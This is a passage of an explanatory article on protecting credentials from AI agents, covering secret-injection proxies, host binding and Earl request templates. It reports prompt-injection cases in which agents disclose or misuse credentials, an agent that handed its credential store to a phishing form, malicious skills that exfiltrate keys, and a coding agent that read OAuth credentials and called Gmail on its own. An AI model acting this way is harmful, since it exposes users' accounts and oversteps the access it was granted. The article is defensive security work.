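# Keeping credentials away from AI agents with secret injection and reviewed request templates

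## Why keep credentials away from an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, together with the program that runs it. To sort a mailbox, file a bug report or look up an order, an agent has to use services that accept requests only from callers who can prove they are authorized. The proof is usually a short string of characters, such as an API key, a password or an access token. Such a string is called a credential, or a secret.

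The easiest way to let an agent use a service is to give it the credential, and many set-ups do this. Some developers now put considerable effort into building agents that can use a mail account or a database without ever holding the credential. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what happens to a credential once an agent has it, which in turn depends on how agents work.

### How an agent calls a service

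A language model only produces text, and the program around it does everything else. The program sends the model a text called the context, which contains standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and a record of the work so far. When the model's output names a tool and supplies values for it, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A long task can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

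Some tools do one narrow thing, such as fetching an order by its number. Others give the model a command line, where it can write and run any code the machine can run. Many tools are provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and services. Others are provided as skills, which are folders containing written instructions for the model and scripts for the agent to run.

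Whatever enters an agent's context tends to stay there for the rest of the task, and often persists longer because the surrounding program also writes it to conversation histories, logs and memory stores. Developers built those systems to store and retrieve information, not to keep it secret.

A service receives a request over HTTP, the web's protocol, as an address, a method such as GET or POST, some headers and perhaps a body. Very often one of the headers carries a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever presents it. The service looks up the token, finds the account and permissions that go with it, and carries out the request without establishing who or what sent it. Anyone who copies the token from a log file can therefore use it just as its owner can, for as long as it remains valid.

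### Where the credentials lie

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, gave their test agents fake credentials by three routes that mirror real deployments: environment variables (named values that an operating system hands to a program when it starts), configuration files, and arguments that a user supplies when launching a script. They note that many agent frameworks run skills directly in the user's own environment, so a skill starts with every variable, credential file and network connection that the host program has. An agent can use the cloud key in the home directory simply because it runs there, without anyone deciding that it may. Security writers call this ambient authority.

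The best figures on how many secrets lie within an agent's reach come from the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, which used compromised software packages to collect secrets from the machines that installed them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) presents a re-scan of the stolen data by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection. The re-scan found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, and a working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine. The machines were not a random sample, since all of them had installed a malicious package and 59% were automated build servers rather than personal computers. But GitGuardian considers the numbers conservative because the attack did not reach agents' memory folders or editor caches.

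MCP configuration files are another place where keys end up. An agent that uses MCP servers needs a file that lists them, and people often put the key straight into that file, partly because they follow the documentation. According to GitGuardian, quickstart guides for popular servers show the key as a command-line argument or store it in the configuration file, which later goes into version control.

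Agents can also get credentials from pasted text. A user in a hurry may paste a key into the chat, or the agent may read a ticket where a colleague pasted one months ago. In GitGuardian's data for 2025, about 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. An agent with access to a team's messages can therefore pick up credentials that nobody meant to give it, even if the agent itself is carefully configured.

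### What can go wrong, with an attacker and without one

Most discussion of the danger concerns prompt injection, in which text the agent reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives instructions and data as a single text, so it sometimes follows instructions contained in a web page, an email or a tool's response. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that no published defence fully prevents this.

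An AI agent that holds credentials can give them away with little prompting. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes a test in which a mock website showed an agent a form asking for an email address, and the agent gave up its entire credential store, which held the address, a password, an API key and a GitHub access token. Okta sells identity software, and it ran this agent on an uncensored model, one without the usual refusals. A single demonstration doesn't show how often such leaks happen and shouldn't be read as a forecast for mainstream products, but it illustrates that the possible loss extends to every credential the agent holds.

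Readable credentials are a risk even without an attacker. Daniele Polencic has described a coding agent that read OAuth credentials from a file and called Gmail directly. (OAuth is a protocol that lets a user authorise a program to act on their account with another service.) The agent could do this because the file was readable and the credentials worked. Defences that look for hostile text would not catch this, because no attacker was involved and there was no such text to find.

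Two design principles for secure systems from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe what is missing. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system should check that every access to every object is authorized.

An agent with a general-purpose token in its environment violates the principle of least privilege, because the token usually permits far more than the task needs. The conflict with complete mediation is less obvious. The mail service checks the token on every request, but nobody checks whether this agent should make this request for this task. Once the agent holds the token, there may be no point on the request's path where anyone could check that.

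In the same paper's glossary, confinement means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. Anyone who gives an agent a secret and tells the agent not to reveal it has to solve this problem for a program whose output nobody can fully predict, so it is much easier to withhold the secret.

### The confused deputy

Withholding the secret still leaves the confused deputy problem, in which a program can be tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

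Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

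Every part worked as designed. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and there were legitimate reasons to write in that directory.

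An agent is in the compiler's position, except that it takes its "file names" from every document it reads. It acts with the authority of the user's credentials on text from people who have no authority. The Tymshare user never obtained the compiler's licence. He only supplied a file name, and the compiler did the damage. Similarly, someone who can steer an agent doesn't need to extract its token if the agent will use the token on request.

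Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. If the compiler had held one capability for the statistics file and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output, it could not have mixed them up. But a typical bearer token proves a broad right and leaves the holder to choose the object and the operation.

### Five stages from a pasted key to a stolen account

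In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues organized these pieces into a chain of five stages. They work at Corvic AI and report a small test of the company's product for keeping credentials away from agents, but the chain does not depend on that product.

| Stage | What happens | If the agent never holds the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A message, prompt, source file, tool definition or MCP configuration contains a reusable secret | Disappears |
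| Propagation | Context, histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it | Disappears |
| Trigger | An injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error calls for disclosure or misuse | Disclosure has nothing to disclose; misuse remains |
| Execution | A token with broad rights authorises reading, writing, deletion or publication | Remains |
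| Persistence | Someone replays a long-lived bearer token outside the original agent and session | Less likely to start from the agent; otherwise remains |

Suppose a user pastes a code-hosting token into a chat so that the agent can fix a bug. The token is now in the context, in the saved conversation, and perhaps in a script the agent wrote. A week later, the agent loads that conversation as memory while reading an issue in which a stranger has planted an instruction. If the agent follows the instruction, it may publish the token or use it to delete a branch. Once the token is published, the stranger can keep using it from elsewhere, even after the user closes the chat.

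Kenney and colleagues describe the first two rows as vanishing "by construction", but only if the secret stays out of both the context that the model receives and everything that the agent's code can inspect while it runs. An agent with a command line can print its environment, so this argument treats it as holding any key stored in an environment variable, even if the key appears in no prompt.

The middle row covers two cases. An instruction to reveal the key fails if the agent doesn't hold it, but an instruction to use the key works as well as before, provided the credential permits the operation. This is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no secret can still invoke an authorised but destructive operation.

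The researchers list persistence among the stages that custody of the secret does not address, but their threat scores suggest that it helps somewhat. They score eight threats before and after, multiplying likelihood by impact on five-point scales, and the replay of long-lived tokens falls from 20 to 8. The two statements are compatible. If the agent cannot leak the token, one likely source of stolen copies is gone, but the token still exists somewhere with the same lifetime, and anyone who obtains it can replay it. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, meant only as a rough order of priority, but that order is still informative. A secret pasted into a prompt drops from 25 to 4, while indirect prompt injection drops only from 25 to 12 and a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15.

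Attackers sometimes break into credential stores. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with its Spaces service, and advised them to replace their credentials. Owners are also slow to cancel leaked credentials. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

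### How often agent skills leak credentials

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed count of leaks through agents themselves. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills. They searched these for words and patterns associated with credentials, then kept the skills whose instructions or code appeared to do something risky with the match, such as sending, storing or logging it. That left 3,156 candidates.

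Each candidate then ran in an isolated container under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with fake credentials that carried a marker unique to the skill, so the researchers could trace any leak to its source. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three more times with an injected instruction hidden in material the skill would read. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with an injected instruction. For each of the 1,427 remaining skills, three reviewers compared what the skill did with the behavior described in its documentation. They cleared 907, mostly because the skill had sent a credential to the destination given in its documentation.

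The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 problems. The reviewers attributed the problems in 437 of these skills to carelessness and judged the remaining 83 skills malicious. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts and secretly sent the user's credential file to an outside address.

The most common problem in the careless skills was exposing information in output, which accounted for 1,007 of their 1,371 problems. This typically happened through print statements that a developer had used for debugging and never removed. A printed token does little harm on a programmer's own screen, but agent frameworks capture what a script prints and put it into the model's context. The token can then reach the model without an attacker being involved, and from there reach anyone who can get the model to repeat it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the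 refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens.

Secrets written directly into a skill's files accounted for 249 problems in 107 skills. Another 110 problems came from developers passing credentials in command-line arguments or web addresses, and five came from leftovers such as temporary files. Of all 520 skills, 394 leaked credentials through printed output, 97 through files, and 68 by sending them to an attacker's address, with some skills using more than one of these channels.

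Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills in their study (89.6%) leak through some channel during normal execution. (The abstract applies the percentage to leaked credentials, but the count is of skills.) Their run records show that 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and were counted as vulnerable because they leaked when the material contained an injected instruction. "Normal execution" therefore has to include a normal task on hostile material. That condition is realistic for an agent that reads the web, but the result doesn't mean that nine in ten skills leak every time.

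The 3.1% figure could overstate or understate the risk. Almost half of the sample (8,343 skills) had no credential-related match, and the share is about 6% among the rest. The true figure may also be higher because the code analysis did not follow secrets from one variable to another, and the two-minute limit on runs may have missed dormant code. The data come from one marketplace and one agent, and the credentials were fake, so the study measured opportunities for theft rather than actual thefts.

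If the real credential never reached the script, a forgotten print statement could print only a worthless value, and the largest leak channel in the study would be much less dangerous. Once a credential has been exposed in a published file, only cancelling it helps. Developers removed secrets from 107 repositories after the researchers reported the problem, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

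### What the count of exposed secrets can show

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. (A hardcoded secret is written directly into code or configuration, and a commit is a saved set of changes.) In MCP configuration files, it found 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, worked when the company tried them.

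A count like this includes only what one company's detectors recognise. Kenney and colleagues, who cite the previous edition, warn that it depends on the detectors' coverage, what the company calls a secret and how it treats duplicates. GitGuardian's figure for 2024 fell from 23.8 million secrets in the previous edition to about 21 million in the current series because the company reprocessed its data back to 2021 with a better filter for false alarms.

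Public commits rose by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets in them, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets. Commits that people made with Claude Code contained a secret 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public commits, but by December their rate had fallen to about the level of human-only commits. GitGuardian adds that a person still decides what to commit.

The count of 2,117 working MCP credentials is a minimum for how many were usable, because the company can test a secret only if it has built a check for that service. Some of the working credentials will open only a test account, and the count excludes configuration files that never left their owners' laptops. The figure is good evidence for the first stage of the chain, in which thousands of people write secrets into files that exist to configure agents. It doesn't measure how many agents then leaked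 or misused a secret.

### Two remedies

Secret injection keeps the credential out of the agent's hands. The agent writes its request without the credential, often using a placeholder that grants no access, and a trusted program between the agent and the service, called the access layer, adds the real value after the request has left the agent's reach. With injection alone, the agent can still request anything the credential permits. Request templates restrict it to operations that people have reviewed in advance. Each template is a stored definition of one operation, and the agent can set only the parameters it declares, such as an order number or a date. The access layer builds the request from these parameters and sends it with the credential attached. A developer can use injection without templates, but templates without injection would be weak, since an agent that holds the credential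 can ignore the template and call the service itself.

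## How can a request carry a secret the agent never holds?

Several products now inject secrets into requests on the network. The agent usually works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where its commands and code run, and the access layer is a proxy, a program that relays the sandbox's traffic to the outside world. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, includes one of these proxies, which is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes the proxy in detail.

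### One request from start to finish

Suppose an agent wants to list the models available through OpenAI's API. Before the agent starts, a person saves the OpenAI key in OpenClaw's store and names api.openai.com as the only host that may receive it. When OpenClaw launches a command for the agent, it puts a placeholder in the environment variable where programs expect to find the key. It also sets variables that route web traffic through the proxy and supply a random password that lets this one command use the proxy. The agent runs an ordinary web client and tells it to send the variable's contents in the authorization header. The client copies the placeholder into the header just as it would copy a real key.

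HTTPS uses a protocol called TLS to encrypt the connection between client and service, so that nothing in between can read or change the request. A proxy that only passed the encrypted data along could not find the placeholder. The client's encrypted connection therefore ends at OpenClaw's proxy, which answers as if it were api.openai.com.

To do that, the proxy needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular host. Clients accept certificates only from authorities on their trusted list, and no public authority should issue one for OpenAI's host name to somebody else's proxy. So the proxy runs its own authority, and the set-up adds that authority to the trusted list used by programs in the sandbox. Eavesdroppers use the same technique in man-in-the-middle attacks. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, describes its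 own proxy as a man in the middle by design.

Anyone who obtained the certificate authority's private key could impersonate any website to the programs that trust it, so developers limit where the key exists and for how long. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), each sandbox gets its own temporary authority, whose private key never leaves a helper process beside the sandbox. The proxy reads the requested host name from the client's first TLS message and creates a matching certificate. OpenClaw creates a new authority each time its main program starts, deletes it at shutdown and never adds it to the operating system's trust list.

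The proxy can now read the request. It finds the placeholder, looks it up among those registered for this command, and compares the destination with the hosts allowed for that secret. It decrypts the placeholder to recover the key only if the destination is allowed. It then opens a second encrypted connection, to the real api.openai.com, and sends the request with the key in place of the placeholder. OpenAI receives a normal authenticated request and returns its list of models, which the proxy passes to the client and the client passes to the agent. Some proxies also search the response for the secret and mask it, in case the service has repeated it.

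OpenClaw's proxy doesn't follow redirects. If the service redirects to another address, the client has to make a new request, which must pass the host check separately. When the command ends, OpenClaw withdraws the command's access to the proxy and closes its connections, so a placeholder found later in a log is useless.

Docker's *Architecture* describes the same process in six steps for Docker Sandboxes. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine, while the proxy runs outside it, on the user's computer. The proxy retrieves the credential only after checking that network policy permits the destination.

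### Why each secret needs a list of hosts

Hiding the secret from the agent doesn't by itself keep it from an attacker. If the proxy filled in the placeholder on every request, an injected instruction could direct the agent to send a request to the attacker's server, and the proxy would add the real key to it.

In 2023, the hosting company Fly.io built a proxy called Tokenizer to keep secrets out of its own web application. *Tokenized Tokens* (Fly.io, 2023) explains that an attacker who took over the application could still have collected secrets by routing requests to a service of their own. Fly.io therefore made it possible to restrict each secret to a list of allowed hosts. Without this restriction, called host binding, a placeholder would be almost as valuable to an attacker as the secret.

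Products differ in how tightly they bind a secret to specific hosts. OpenClaw requires exact host names and never sends a secret that has no hosts listed. Gondolin, a virtual-machine sandbox documented in Earendil Works' *Secrets Handling*, accepts wildcards, which are convenient but cover every host that fits the pattern. Even a list of exact names can be broad. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists six domains for its built-in GitHub service, including the main API and the site where people post code snippets, and the proxy can add the user's GitHub token to requests for any of them. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends a host list but also offers an "unrestricted" setting, which removes the protection of host binding, for callers whose destinations nobody can list in advance.

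OpenClaw and Gondolin refuse requests to hosts outside the list. Anthropic's proxy forwards them with the placeholder still in place, so the outside host receives a meaningless string. Both approaches keep the secret safe, but a refusal makes the cause of the failure easier to find.

In addition to Docker's built-in agents, people can install third-party packages called kits. Each kit specifies which credentials it uses and which domains should receive them. The user has to approve both, and Docker stores the approval separately from the secret. If the kit starts unattended and no approval exists, the sandbox runs without the credential.

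Host binding restricts where a secret can go but doesn't limit the agent's other traffic. In OpenClaw, a request without a placeholder can reach any host unless the operator also sets an egress allowlist, a list of the outside destinations a program may contact. Gondolin automatically adds every host that may receive a secret to its allowlist.

Some proxies inject secrets without a placeholder. E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* describes cloud sandboxes in which a rule for each host specifies which header the proxy writes and which secret goes in it. The agent's code calls the service without a credential, and the proxy adds the header, replacing any header of the same name that the code sent. The proxy adds the secret only to requests for the host named in the rule, but it does so for every HTTPS request to that host, whereas a placeholder marks the requests that are meant to carry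 a secret. If the proxy cannot find the secret, perhaps because someone misspelled its name, it removes the header and forwards the request anyway, so the developer sees only a login error from the service.

### Where the secret sits in five designs

A network proxy is only one place to put the secret. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes asm-exec, a wrapper that runs on the agent's machine. OpenAI's *Shell* covers a placeholder proxy for containers that OpenAI hosts. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* presented two further arrangements for agents that Anthropic runs for developers, one for tools and one for code repositories. Fly.io's Tokenizer, which is older than all of these, encrypts a secret so that an untrusted program can store it but not read it.

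| Design | Before the request | What the caller holds | During the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper (AWS's asm-exec) | In AWS Secrets Manager | The secret's name, in a special reference | In the wrapper's memory and in the arguments of the command it starts |
| Placeholder proxy (OpenAI's domain_secrets, Docker Sandboxes) | OpenAI: in the developer's API call. Docker: usually in the computer's keychain | A placeholder | In the proxy, outside the sandbox |
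| Tool proxy with a vault (Anthropic's Managed Agents) | In a vault outside the sandbox | No credential for the service, only tools to call | In the tool proxy |
| Authentication bundled with a resource (Anthropic's git remotes) | With the process that sets up the sandbox | A repository connection that already works | Anthropic does not specify |
| Encrypted secret (Fly.io's Tokenizer) | With the application, encrypted | The encrypted secret | In Tokenizer, which decrypts it |

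An agent with access to AWS can normally fetch a password from Secrets Manager in plain text, which puts the password in the agent's context. AWS's toolkit instructs the agent to write a reference to the password instead and to run its command through a wrapper called asm-exec. The wrapper fetches the password, puts it into the command's arguments and starts the command as a child process. A second component inspects each tool call before it runs and blocks attempts to fetch the password directly.

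AWS calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". The real password briefly exists on the agent's side, inside a command that the agent chose and whose output it reads. A forgotten debugging line could print it, as in the skills that Chen and colleagues studied. The advantage is that the wrapper works with nearly any program. AWS gives examples for two database clients, a web request and a container start, and the wrapper doesn't depend on how any of them log in.

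OpenAI's hosted containers use a placeholder proxy. The developer lists a domain, a name and a value for each secret. The model and the container receive only the name, such as $API_KEY, and a helper program beside the container adds the value to requests for approved destinations. The containers have no network access by default. An administrator must allow a domain for the whole organization, and the developer must then enable it in the request to OpenAI.

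Docker stores the secret in the operating system's keychain. The keychain can instead hold only a reference to a password manager, where the proxy looks up the secret when it needs it. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in an ordinary file protected only by file permissions, so any program that can read the file can take them. The protection from keeping secrets outside the sandbox therefore depends on how secure the host computer is.

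**The tool proxy**

Anthropic previously ran everything in one container, where the code Claude wrote shared an environment with the credentials. An attacker only had to inject an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered narrower tokens insufficient, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

Claude's MCP tool calls now go to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to find the right credential in the vault and calls the outside service itself, so neither Claude nor the program that runs it handles the credential. Claude picks a tool and supplies values, and the tool determines what the web request looks like, whereas an agent behind a placeholder proxy writes the request itself. This leaves less room for proxy errors, but it works only for services that somebody has wrapped in an MCP server.

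Many useful command-line tools expect a key in an environment variable. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic later extended its vaults to cover these tools. The variable in the sandbox holds a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. Anthropic offers this placeholder proxy alongside its tool proxy.

When Anthropic's software sets up a sandbox, it uses the code repository's access token to copy the code, then builds the token into the local git remote, the stored connection git uses to exchange changes with a server. Claude can then fetch and push code with the usual git commands without handling the token.

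Anthropic doesn't explain how this setup keeps the token away from other code in the sandbox. Git normally stores a remote's address in a plain configuration file inside the repository, so any program in the sandbox could read a token written into that address. But Anthropic says tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, so it presumably does something else.

Fly.io built Tokenizer for its main web application, not for AI agents. The application had accumulated secrets over the years, and Fly.io's engineers trusted it less than any other part of their system. Anyone can encrypt a secret with Tokenizer's public key, but only Tokenizer has the private key that decrypts it. The application stores the encrypted secret and attaches it to each request, along with an instruction such as which header to put it in. Tokenizer decrypts the secret, fills the header and forwards the request.

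Because each request carries its own encrypted secret, Tokenizer needs no database and stays small enough to audit easily. The application sends its requests to Tokenizer explicitly, over ordinary HTTP, so Tokenizer doesn't have to impersonate the destination. The weak point is the private key, because anyone who obtained it could decrypt every secret encrypted so far. OpenClaw's placeholders are also encrypted and follow the same idea.

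### GitHub's proxy for the model key

An agent also needs a credential to reach its own language model. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how the company's Agentic Workflows keep this credential from the agent. These workflows run agents inside GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds and tests. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one virtual machine, and every process there can read the environment variables and configuration files that contain tokens.

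GitHub's engineers wanted agents to hold no secrets, so they put the agent in its own container and controlled its outbound connections. Internet traffic passes through a firewall that allows only listed domains. MCP calls go to a gateway in a separate container, and only that gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. Calls to the model go through an isolated API proxy, which holds the model provider's key. GitHub also holds the agent's changes to the repository until the agent has finished and the changes have been checked.

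GitHub's *Security Architecture* cautions that the API proxy does not check who is calling, so any code running in the agent's container can send requests through it. A malicious script could therefore use the model at the owner's expense, but it could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

GitHub acknowledges "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility" in building agents without secrets. A coding agent needs compilers, interpreters, scripts and the repository. Most of these are already on the virtual machine prepared by the customer's workflow, but an isolated container lacks them. Reinstalling them would duplicate that setup and require the firewall to allow more download sites. GitHub also says that many coding agents are built to run with full access to the machine and break if they are simply put in a container.

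As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's file system, with empty directories covering selected paths. The agent runs in a chroot jail, which makes this edited view look like the whole file system. It can use the tools already on the machine without a second installation. But its isolation from secrets now depends both on the proxies and on whether GitHub has covered every path that contains a secret.

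Docker has a similar problem with project files. It can give a sandbox a read-only view of a repository so that the agent cannot damage the original. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this view includes files that git ignores, such as the .env files where developers often keep keys. An agent can read a key from such a file even if the proxy protects the copy in the keychain.

### When replacing a header is not enough

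Swapping a header works when the client sends the secret unchanged where the proxy looks for it. Many services authenticate differently.

**Keys in the address or body.** Some services expect the key in the web address or the body of the request. OpenClaw's proxy searches both for placeholders. Gondolin replaces placeholders only in headers by default. It can also search the query string, the part of an address after the question mark, but not the path or the body. Anthropic lets the developer turn replacement on or off in headers and bodies for each credential, and both are on by default.

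Anthropic recommends having the proxy fill in placeholders only in request headers, where the service permits it. An agent often builds the request body from material it is working on, so a placeholder can end up there by accident or because of an injected instruction. If the proxy then fills it in, the real key becomes part of a document or message. This can happen even on an approved host, because host binding doesn't distinguish a login header from the text of a public comment.

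Replacing a placeholder in a request body with the real key also usually changes the body's length, which clients usually send in advance. For bodies of up to 100 MiB, OpenClaw's proxy collects the whole body, makes the replacement and sends the corrected length. It forwards larger bodies in pieces without sending a length, and some services reject such requests.

Basic authentication, an older scheme, joins the user name and password and encodes the pair in base64, so a simple text search cannot find the placeholder. OpenClaw and Gondolin decode the header, replace the placeholder with the real credential, and encode the result again.

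Replacing a placeholder with the real secret doesn't work for some services that require signed requests, because the secret is never sent. The client uses the secret to compute a signature over the request, often an HMAC, and the service checks it by repeating the computation with its own copy of the secret. AWS uses such a scheme, called Signature Version 4 (SigV4), for most of its services. A client that holds only a placeholder computes the wrong signature, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace. Anthropic warns developers that its environment-variable credentials will not work with clients that sign requests this way.

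Alternatively, the proxy can sign the request itself. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes how this works in its OpenShell sandbox. The client signs the request with placeholder keys, and the proxy replaces that signature with one made with the real keys. To sign, the proxy must know which AWS service and region the request is for. OpenShell users name the service in a policy, and the proxy reads the region from the host name. Varlock's *AWS SigV4 Plugin* describes a similar proxy that reads both from the client's original signature.

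A proxy that signs requests has to reproduce every detail the client would have signed. When the signature must cover the body, NVIDIA's proxy has to hold the whole body in memory first, and it rejects any body over 10 MiB. Neither NVIDIA's proxy nor Varlock's plugin can handle uploads in which each piece has its own signature. Varlock's plugin also blocks a format that current AWS software uses by default for some uploads, so developers have to change a setting. It doesn't support pre-signed URLs, which carry the signature in the link.

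Tokenizer could already compute HMAC signatures in 2023. Docker does something similar for SSH, a remote login protocol that many developers use with git. The private key stays on the user's computer, where a helper creates signatures for programs in the sandbox. Those programs cannot copy the key, but any of them can request a signature.

The PostgreSQL database can authenticate users with a method called SCRAM. The server sends a challenge, and the client computes an answer that proves it knows the password. Because the client doesn't send the password itself, the proxy has nothing to replace, as with a signature.

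*sproxy (secure proxy)*, a small open-source project, solves this by acting as the database server. The agent's database client connects to sproxy on the same machine and logs in with a token that works only for the current session. sproxy then opens its own connection to the real database, whose address the policy fixes in advance, and logs in with the real password. sproxy has to implement the database's protocol to do this, so a developer would have to write similar support for every other database that uses such a login. AWS's wrapper doesn't need this support because it gives the real password to the database client, but that puts the password back on the agent's machine.

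When an OAuth access token expires, the proxy can put the real refresh token into the outgoing request, but the service returns a new access token, which reaches the sandbox in plain form unless something intercepts the response. Anthropic states that its substitution works only on outgoing requests and advises developers to do such exchanges themselves and store the result in the vault. For MCP credentials, Anthropic refreshes expired tokens outside the sandbox and sends the refresh token only to the address the developer fixed when creating the credential.

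Docker runs the token exchange through its proxy and gives the sandbox a placeholder instead of the real token. A kit can turn this masking off, which lets the real token into the sandbox. Docker does not run the exchange over an unencrypted connection. Fly.io built a second small program, SSOkenizer, that completes the OAuth login and returns the token to the application already encrypted for Tokenizer.

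**Clients that reject the proxy's certificate.** Some programs use their own trust lists. OpenClaw and sproxy get many of these programs to accept the proxy's certificate by setting the environment variables that common tools read to find their trust lists. Other programs accept only one particular certificate for a host (pinning), and they will reject the proxy's certificate regardless of the trust list.

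For such hosts, both products let the operator pass the encrypted connection through untouched. The program can then connect, but the proxy cannot replace the placeholder with the secret, so the service rejects the login. The program has to authenticate another way or go without the service. Docker also doesn't inject credentials for programs that ignore the proxy settings, though a second proxy still catches their traffic and applies the network policy.

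## How does a reviewed template limit what the agent can ask for?

Host binding can't allow a request to read a file on GitHub while blocking one to delete a repository, because both go to api.github.com. A request template can, because a person writes the request in advance and stores it in a file, and the agent only fills in a few values.

Earl (2026) is an open-source program built around such files. Earl's *Introduction* describes it as both a command-line tool and an MCP server, so an agent can run it from a shell or use its operations as ordinary tools. Mathematic, a non-profit, maintains Earl, and the claims about its security come from its developers.

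### One template, part by part

A template is a text file in HCL, a configuration language that people mostly use to describe servers and networks. Earl's *HTTP* guide includes a template that opens an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or a request, and gives it an optional parameter for the issue's text. A shorter version without that parameter looks like this:

```
version  = 1
provider = "github"

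command "create_issue" {
  title       = "Create issue"
  summary     = "File a new issue in one repository"
  description = "Use this to report a bug. Returns the issue's number and address."

  param "owner" {
    type     = "string"
    required = true
  }
  param "repo" {
    type     = "string"
    required = true
  }
  param "title" {
    type     = "string"
    required = true
  }

  annotations {
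    secrets = ["github.token"]
    mode    = "write"
  }

  operation {
    method   = "POST"
    protocol = "http"
    url      = "https://api.github.com/repos/{{ args.owner }}/{{ args.repo }}/issues"
    headers  = { Accept = "application/vnd.github+json" }

    body {
      kind  = "json"
      value = { title = "{{ args.title }}" }
    }

    auth {
      secret = "github.token"
      kind   = "bearer"
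    }
  }

  result {
    decode = "json"
    output = "Opened issue {{ result.number }}: {{ result.html_url }}"
  }
}
```

The operation's full name, github.create_issue, combines the provider and the command. Each "param" block declares one value that the agent may supply. Earl's *Template Schema* lists seven parameter types, from text and whole numbers to arrays and objects, and an optional parameter can have a default. The annotations name the secrets that the command needs and mark it as a read or a write. If the mode isn't set, it defaults to "write", and Earl asks for confirmation before running the command.

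The "operation" block contains the request, with double braces marking the values Earl fills in. Its "auth" part tells Earl to send a bearer token, which it identifies only by its name in the operating system's keychain. Because the file contains no credential, a team can keep it in a shared repository and review it like any other code. Instead of a bearer token, the template can use an API key (in a header, the URL or a cookie), a user name and password, or an OAuth login that Earl renews automatically. None of these options works for services that require a signature on every request, such as AWS.

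The "result" block says how to read the service's response and what to pass on to the agent.

A hand-written MCP tool, like those behind Anthropic's tool proxy, can restrict an agent as tightly as an Earl template can. But a reviewer has to read a program to find out what the tool can do, whereas an Earl template for a web request is a few dozen lines of declarations. Earl also supports templates for SQL queries, browser steps and shell scripts, and this advantage shrinks for the ones that run shell scripts.

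### What the model sees

The model gets the operation's name, summary, description and parameters. According to Earl, the address, method, headers, authentication and body stay in the template file and do not appear in the tool's description or any response. Earl's *Best practices* advises writing the description for the agent and explaining when to use the command and what it returns, because the agent has no other text for choosing between commands.

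Earl's *MCP Integration* describes two ways to present a collection of templates. In full mode, every template becomes a separate tool, and the model receives all the descriptions at the start. In discovery mode, the model receives only a search tool and a call tool. It searches for something like "report a bug on GitHub", gets a ranked list of matching operations with their parameters, and calls one by name. Discovery mode keeps a large collection from filling the context, but it adds a step.

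Earl limits the agent by accepting only the name of a template and values for its parameters. Earl's *Security Model* states that no command exists for sending a raw request. This limit doesn't depend on keeping the request out of the model's context. By default, Earl looks for templates in a folder inside the current project, where a coding agent may well be able to open them. The agent would find a web address and the name of a key, but it couldn't do much with either. An agent that could edit the templates would be far more dangerous. Earl's developers assume that the agent can't, and they recommend running it under a separate user account without permission to change the templates.

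### From the agent's command to the answer

Suppose a user asks the agent to report a broken login page. The agent runs this command:

```
earl call github.create_issue --owner acme --repo shop --title "Login page shows an error"
```

An agent connected through MCP would instead call a tool named github.create_issue with the same three values.

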